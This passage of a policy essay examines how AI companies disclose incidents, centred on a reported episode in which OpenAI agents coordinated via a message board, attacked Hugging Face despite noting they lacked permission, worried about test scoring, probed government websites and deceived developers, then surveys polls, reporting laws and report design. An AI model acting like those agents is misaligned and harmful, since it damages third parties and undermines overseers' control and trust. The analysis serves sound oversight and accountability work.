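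The disclosures don't fit the advertising theory well. A company that disclosed failures to impress customers would choose impressive ones. Inventing earnings data or sending a police department a tip that ends up in the spam folder doesn't make a model look powerful. The wiki incident, in which many agents organised themselves for two months, would have been better publicity than any of these, but OpenAI kept quiet about it. OpenAI also says it paused some training and left its largest planned training run on hold, at significant cost. Companies may still describe their failures flatteringly, for instance by dwelling on the agents' ingenuity and saying less about the staff who missed the signs.

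Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic cybersecurity could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI's account partly supports this view. The company had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests, and its monitors of the agents' reasoning weren't running during them. But the agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, which basic precautions don't always stop. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was weak controls combined with models that had improved faster than expected.

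These explanations justify distrust of different things. Poor security is a reason to doubt how OpenAI manages its tests, and better isolation would fix it. When agents attack a third party after noting that they probably lack permission, that is a reason to doubt the models, which would still have this tendency in a more secure test. A customer who gives an agent access to email and files should care more about the models' behavior, because the agent can't do its job in isolation.

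According to The Next Web, California's attorney general was investigating the break-in by early September, and 15 states had demanded that evidence be kept. Unlike METR, an attorney general can compel a company to hand over documents, so such an investigation could show how complete the August report was.

### More trust in what?

The disclosures gave outsiders reason to trust OpenAI's factual account of the break-in. Investigators with access to a large part of the record published their own account without seeing OpenAI's, and the two agree on the main events. Both describe isolated agents finding one another through a message board and attacking Hugging Face while expressing concern about how the test was scored.

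These disclosures gave less reason to trust OpenAI to volunteer what outsiders don't yet know. It volunteered the missed warnings of May, but not the wiki incident, even when members of Congress asked about similar cases. One could measure this kind of honesty by taking incidents that a company knew about and outsiders discovered independently, and counting how many the company disclosed first. A company that disclosed eight out of ten first is probably disclosing most of what it knows. The wiki incident is the clearest such case for OpenAI, and it counts against the company, but one case can't establish a rate. Outsiders also have little reason to publicise something a company has already announced, so failures to disclose will get more attention than successes. A body such as METR could keep a fairer count.

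According to ABC News, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. On the same day, Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found failed attempts on a Canadian government site but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. OpenAI said its review was continuing, so it may not have known about these attempts. If it didn't, they are evidence about how well it tracks its agents rather than about its honesty.

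All these incidents came to light partly because they left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face could see an intruder, and anyone could read the wiki. But a model that deceives its developers inside the company leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Several of OpenAI's six reports in September described such cases, so outsiders know it sometimes discloses them, but they have almost no way of telling how many it leaves out.

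None of this is a reason to think better of companies that disclosed less. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If the August report led someone to switch from OpenAI to a competitor that disclosed less, they would be treating a lack of disclosure as a lack of incidents, the mistake that led to the worst result in the two-company example.

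### What the polls can show

Several polls came out in the months after the break-in, and every poll that gave figures found the public wary. These polls are poor evidence of what effect the disclosures had.

| Poll | When it appeared | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research | Reported 29 August | Whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | More than half are, up from 37% in 2021 |
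| CNBC/Generation Lab, ages 18 to 34 | Reported 29 August | Trust in named executives to act responsibly with AI | More than 75% distrust Anthropic's Dario Amodei; about 70% distrust OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% say "too fast" |

The first two results come from The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) and the third from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Only Pew's result includes an earlier figure, from five years before. Much else happened in AI in those years, so the rise can't be attributed to one summer's events. The AP-NORC question also measures a view about policy, so someone who trusts OpenAI completely could still answer that AI is moving too fast.

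Anger at the industry was growing before July for reasons unrelated to escaped agents. The News International reports that local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025. Residents objected to water use, rising electricity bills and the loss of farmland. Amodei has called the industry's problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of scepticism about large institutions. Surveys in Europe and the United States had also found distrust of AI executives by 20 August, before OpenAI's full report and the wiki story, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026).

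Isolating the effect of the disclosures would require polls that asked the same question about each company in early July, late July and mid-September. OpenAI made its admission about Hugging Face between the first two dates, and the wiki incident was exposed between the last two. If people care about candour as much as the experiments on nuclear managers suggest, trust in OpenAI's honesty should have fallen more, relative to its rivals, in the second interval than in the first. Even then, a small change would mean little, because two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about 4 points through chance alone.

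The question would also have to name the companies. In November YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so the answers can't show whether people distinguish a company that reports its failures from one that doesn't.

The CNBC/Generation Lab survey did ask about named people, and its results don't suggest that young Americans were making that distinction in August. They distrusted Altman about as much as Zuckerberg. Altman's company had just admitted that its agents had attacked another firm, while Zuckerberg's was in the news for a settlement over social media's effects on young people. Amodei, who has warned publicly about AI agents taking over parts of the internet, did slightly worse than either. His warnings may have frightened people, or many respondents may not have known who he was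 and so declined to trust him. Asking respondents what each executive's company had disclosed would show whether they had any disclosures in mind.

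## Rules and incentives for reporting AI incidents

Someone who read every AI company's incident reports could still trust the wrong company, because the number of reports depends on both how often a company's systems fail and what share of those failures it reports. Readers can't separate the two from the reports alone.

Suppose a careful company has 2 incidents a year and reports 90 per cent of them, while a careless one has 6 and reports 20 per cent. The careful company publishes an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 reports a year, and the careless one 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A reader who counts reports will think the careful company is more dangerous, although it has a third as many incidents. The careless company would look worse only if it reported more than 30 per cent of its incidents, since 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. A law that makes both companies report everything puts them in the right order:

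| | Incidents a year | Share reported voluntarily | Voluntary reports | Reports if both must report everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Careless company | 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 6 |

But a law can only make a company report the incidents it knows about. If the careless company reports 20 per cent of its incidents because its staff notice no others, it can obey the law and still publish 1.2 reports a year. The law therefore also needs to require companies to look for incidents. A rise in reports can then be a good sign, as it may have been in Michigan's hospitals, where incident reports rose almost sixfold while lawsuits fell.

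Without a law, outsiders can partly correct the ranking by finding incidents independently and checking what share of them the company had already reported. If the careless company had reported two out of ten, outsiders would estimate that its 1.2 reports a year represent 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 incidents. This method will probably underestimate incidents, because companies are more likely to report those that outsiders could have found anyway.

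### Should people treat silence as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that companies could not benefit from silence. Suppose each company has a safety score from 1 to 5, which it can publish or withhold but can't lie about. A company with a 5 publishes it. Buyers then know that no silent company has a 5, so a company with a 4 publishes too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and then the 2s, until only companies with a 1 stay silent. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent company has a 1, and companies will disclose without a law requiring it.

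The argument works only if buyers know that a silent company has something to disclose. Every company in the example has a score, but an AI company may or may not have had an incident. Suppose 40 per cent of AI companies have a serious incident in a given year and half of those publish it. The probability that a silent company had one is

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25.

Of every four companies that disclose no incidents, one has had an incident and three have clean records, so readers can't tell from silence alone whether a particular company's record is clean.

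People are too trusting even when silence has only one sensible explanation. In a 2021 experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player look at a secret number from 1 to 5 and either show it to a second player or show nothing. The first player earned more if the second guessed high, and the second earned more by guessing accurately. The first players showed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. When shown nothing, many of the second players guessed too high unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Feedback also helped people judge AI assistants, but the public rarely gets feedback on its judgments of AI companies.

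A regulator could make a lack of reported incidents easier to interpret by requiring every company to sign a statement each quarter, even if it has nothing to report. A company that wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing. Readers would also know that the company had at least considered whether it had incidents to report.

### Does it pay to go first?

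Crisis researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. The idea comes from research on trials, where Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found in 1993 that damaging evidence hurt a side less with mock jurors if that side's own lawyer revealed it first. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen reported a similar result for organisations in 2005. People found an organisation more credible if it disclosed a crisis itself than if someone else did, and those who found it more credible tended to think the crisis was less severe.

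A company would welcome both effects, but only the first helps calibrate trust, because coming forward is some evidence of honesty. The crisis is equally severe whoever announces it, so people who think it milder because the company spoke first are judging it less accurately. Disclosure caused a similar problem in the Korean hospital experiment by making people less likely to think that an error had occurred.

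Like the experiments on nuclear managers and doctors, these studies typically compare disclosing a problem with having someone else expose it, not with the problem staying secret. A meta-analysis that pooled them would estimate the advantage of disclosure over exposure more precisely, but it would still lack the comparison with problems that stay secret.

The advantage may also disappear when people recognise the tactic. In a 2003 study by Dolnik, Case and Williams, stealing thunder stopped working once the opposing lawyer pointed it out to jurors. Critics who call AI companies' disclosures marketing could have the same effect, whether or not they are right. A company can best answer them by disclosing incidents that make it look incompetent and by letting outsiders see which incidents it left out.

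### What the databases and company filings leave out

Researchers build the main public databases of AI incidents largely from news coverage. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They warn that such records miss whatever the media missed and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A rising total doesn't by itself mean more danger, as with raw reports of illness after vaccination.

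The databases are more useful for showing how organisations react. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses described in 6,893 entries. They started from an existing list of safety measures but had to add categories such as legal action and "Avoidance & Denial". More than three-quarters of the entries included at least one response from the added categories. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need. They relied on one news article per entry and did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced.

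Companies listed on American stock markets must also tell investors about their "material" risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents involving such companies and checked whether the company's filings before and after each incident mentioned that type of risk. In half the cases, the filings never mentioned it. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

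Companies were more likely to disclose risks that could lose them money. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as wrong answers and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company whose product fails may lose customers or a lawsuit, but nobody in particular can sue it for making public debate worse. Overall, the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

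Even a filing that mentions the right risk may give little information about it. In 845 cases, a company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45 per cent of these cases, and in another 44 per cent they made changes that added nothing about the risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. The filings also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

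A second study from autumn 2026 looked beyond stock market filings. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports and other public documents of 200 very large companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found none from 32 of the 100 largest companies, and estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 2 acknowledged misalignment. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging any risk.

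Neither study shows that these companies are hiding incidents, since a mining firm, for example, may have few AI risks to mention. Requiring every company to mention AI risks could make the warnings useless, because identical warnings from every company wouldn't help readers tell which ones face greater risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity in which companies' warnings were associated with later breaches until 2011, when official guidance led companies to warn investors regardless of their exposure.

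Compulsory reporting has a better record. Allmendinger and colleagues note that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies that had to report their emissions cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. AI incidents are harder to count than injuries or tonnes of carbon, so AI reporting would first need a common definition of an incident.

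### What the law requires

Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but they define incidents differently. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* contains the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Counsel Stack reproduces the incident section of SB 53, California's law on "frontier" models (the largest general-purpose ones). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's frontier-model law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

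| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities |
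| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the police or a safety agency in the 24-hour cases |

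The Article 73 duties will not bind companies until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

A short reporting deadline does little if the countdown starts late. Under the EU code, it starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California it starts when the company discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay by waiting for certainty. None of these countdowns starts if a company never looks for incidents. The EU code partly addresses this by having companies search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users how to report problems.

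The definitions of an incident are a bigger weakness. For an incident to count, both state laws mostly require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its threshold. The attack does seem to fit the EU code's category for cyberattacks. But The Next Web points out that the wiki incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

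Companies are also the first to judge whether an incident must be reported. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's staff investigate each incident and then decide whether the law requires a report. In California, members of the public can submit reports too, so the wiki's moderators could have written to the state. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

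The penalties are modest. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. If such a company expects to lose $20 million in business by reporting an incident, and sees a 10 per cent chance of being caught if it doesn't, the expected first fine is at most $100,000. A fine that small won't persuade it to report, though fear of a lawsuit or of losing customers might.

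Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company that already reports its incidents has a reason to want rules that bind its rivals too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The request is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since stricter rules could also burden smaller competitors, but the two-company example shows why a careful company would make it.

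### Which reports the public sees

None of these four sets of rules requires anyone to publish individual incident reports. The EU reports go to officials. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information in annual reports due starting in January 2027. New York will do the same starting in January 2028.

The European Commission (2025) argues in draft guidance on Article 73 that reporting will build public trust in AI "through proper oversight". This could happen without the public reading any reports, if competent officials examine them and say what they found. O'Neill's intelligent accountability works this way, but it requires assessors to report in enough detail for people to judge the institution.

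Anonymous totals don't show how many incidents each company had. If the careful company reports both of its incidents and the careless one reports all 6 of its own, the state will announce that two companies had 8 incidents between them. A reader who knows only this will assume 4 each, which is too high for the careful company and too low for the careless one. The totals can correct people's views of the industry, but they lead readers to blame every company for the worst one's incidents and to give the careful one no credit.

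Naming companies in incident reports would give them a stronger incentive to improve but make them somewhat less candid. A compromise would be to name companies only when outsiders were harmed or when the company missed its deadline. New York's new office may be able to require something like this, because the law lets it make rules about publishing information after an incident. Illinois, the third state with such a law, will require independent audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor with access to the incident records could tell the public whether a company reports what it should, without publishing every case.

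### How aviation divides the work

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews.

American aviation handles near misses and accidents separately. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details and shares what it learns. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

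The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents. It has a legal right to the evidence and publishes reports that name the airline and the aircraft. The airline and manufacturer help collect facts, but the board determines the cause. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct an investigation.

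In an AI version, a confidential scheme would receive reports of agents' failed attempts to escape a test, so that other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. If an agent got into somebody else's computers, an independent board would investigate and publish its findings. The board would set its own scope, whereas OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded several of the subjects on which the public most needed an outside view. The board would also need intact evidence, and OpenAI's repairs in July happened to wipe the agents' message board. To protect evidence, Article 73 requires a company to tell the authorities before it alters a system in ways that could affect the investigation.

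Existing AI rules mostly ignore near misses. The EU code defines one as a serious incident that "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but asks companies to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident. So AI companies may not get the kind of warning that TWA's pilots needed.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an engineer at one of them could probably identify a rival from a technical description. Confidential reports also give the public no evidence about a particular company. Voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is, even in aviation, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. A confidential scheme can therefore make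 AI safer without making trust in any one company more warranted. Evidence for that trust would have to come from the published investigations. Companies would have a reason to avoid these by describing public failures as near misses, so the independent board, not the company, should classify each incident.

### What an incident report should contain

Suppose an AI agent sends emails from a customer's account without permission. A short public report could look like this:

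| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What happened | An agent sent 40 emails from one customer's account on 3 March. Staff noticed on 5 March and told the customer that day. |
| Severity | Level 2 of 7. Minor harm to one customer, and one of two safeguards failed. |
| How often | Staff found this behaviour in 3 of the 40,000 runs they checked. |
| What is unknown | Whether earlier versions of the agent did the same. |
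| What changed | The agent now needs approval to send an email. It sent none without approval in 100,000 repeat tests. |
| Who checked | An outside auditor read the records of all 40,000 runs but did not examine the new safeguard. |
| Next update | 2 April, or sooner if staff find another case. |

A company's account of an incident should include the most embarrassing part. Cruise lost its regulators' trust by leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The account should also give separate dates for the incident, its discovery and its publication. Customers should be told first, as patients were in Michigan. A full account can help people sue, and can help attackers if the flaw still exists. Future models may also learn from a detailed description of how an agent escaped its monitors. The company can disclose the incident immediately and withhold the method until it has fixed the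 flaw, as long as it says so.

A severity rating helps people who can't judge the technical details of an incident. Like the nuclear industry's scale, an AI scale should count failed safeguards as well as harm. All companies have to use the same scale, with definitions published in advance. A high rating may cause alarm even when the danger has passed. Companies will also be tempted to rate their own incidents too low. An outside body could assign the rating instead, though that would take longer.

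To work out how often a failure occurs, readers need both the number of cases and the number of runs checked. OpenAI reported 27 summaries in which a model instructed itself, but not how many runs it had checked. Even a finding of no cases means little without that number. If staff check n runs at random and find nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 runs. These figures cost money to collect and may reveal how heavily customers use a product. Publishing them can also backfire, because readers told of 3 cases in 40,000 runs may remember only the cases.

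Saying what is unknown can protect trust when the news gets worse, as it did in Stedtnitz and colleagues' vaccine experiment. But exaggerating doubt misleads people, as the CDC's page on autism did. An incident report should therefore name the specific question that remains open and say how staff will answer it. The draft EU form, *Reporting Template* (2025), asks companies which further investigations they plan. However, journalists and lawyers may quote the doubts without the rest of the report.

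A claim to have fixed the problem needs a test that could have failed. At the old rate of 3 in 40,000, staff would expect only 0.75 cases in 10,000 tests, and the chance of seeing none would be about

e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47.

Even if the fix did nothing, there would therefore be a nearly even chance of seeing no cases in 10,000 tests. At the old rate, 100,000 tests would produce 7.5 cases on average, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the fix works, as long as the agent behaves in tests as it does with customers. White and Eiser found that good policies affected trust more than single good events did, so readers may well give a company credit for a lasting change. However, describing a safeguard can help people get around it, and a company that announces a fix too early will look worse if the fix fails.

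Readers also need to know who checked the report, what that person saw, who paid, and what the agreement excluded from the check. In Slovic's nuclear study, a local board with the power to close the plant raised trust the most. An outside check takes time, so the first notice should go out before the check is complete and say that it is unfinished. Outside checks also expose trade secrets, and an assessor who depends on the company for access may soften the wording. If the expert never saw the records, the sentence "an independent expert reviewed this incident" would raise trust without giving readers a reason for it.

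A company that has to give a date for its next update can't just wait for the public to forget an incident. The EU code requires companies to update officials, but not the public, at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send them a final report within 60 days after that. In each update, the company should state whether the situation has changed or only its knowledge of it. Fukushima's rising severity ratings left this unclear. Regular updates also put the incident back in the news, and repeated coverage can make a small risk seem larger. When staff have found nothing new, one dated sentence on the original page is enough.
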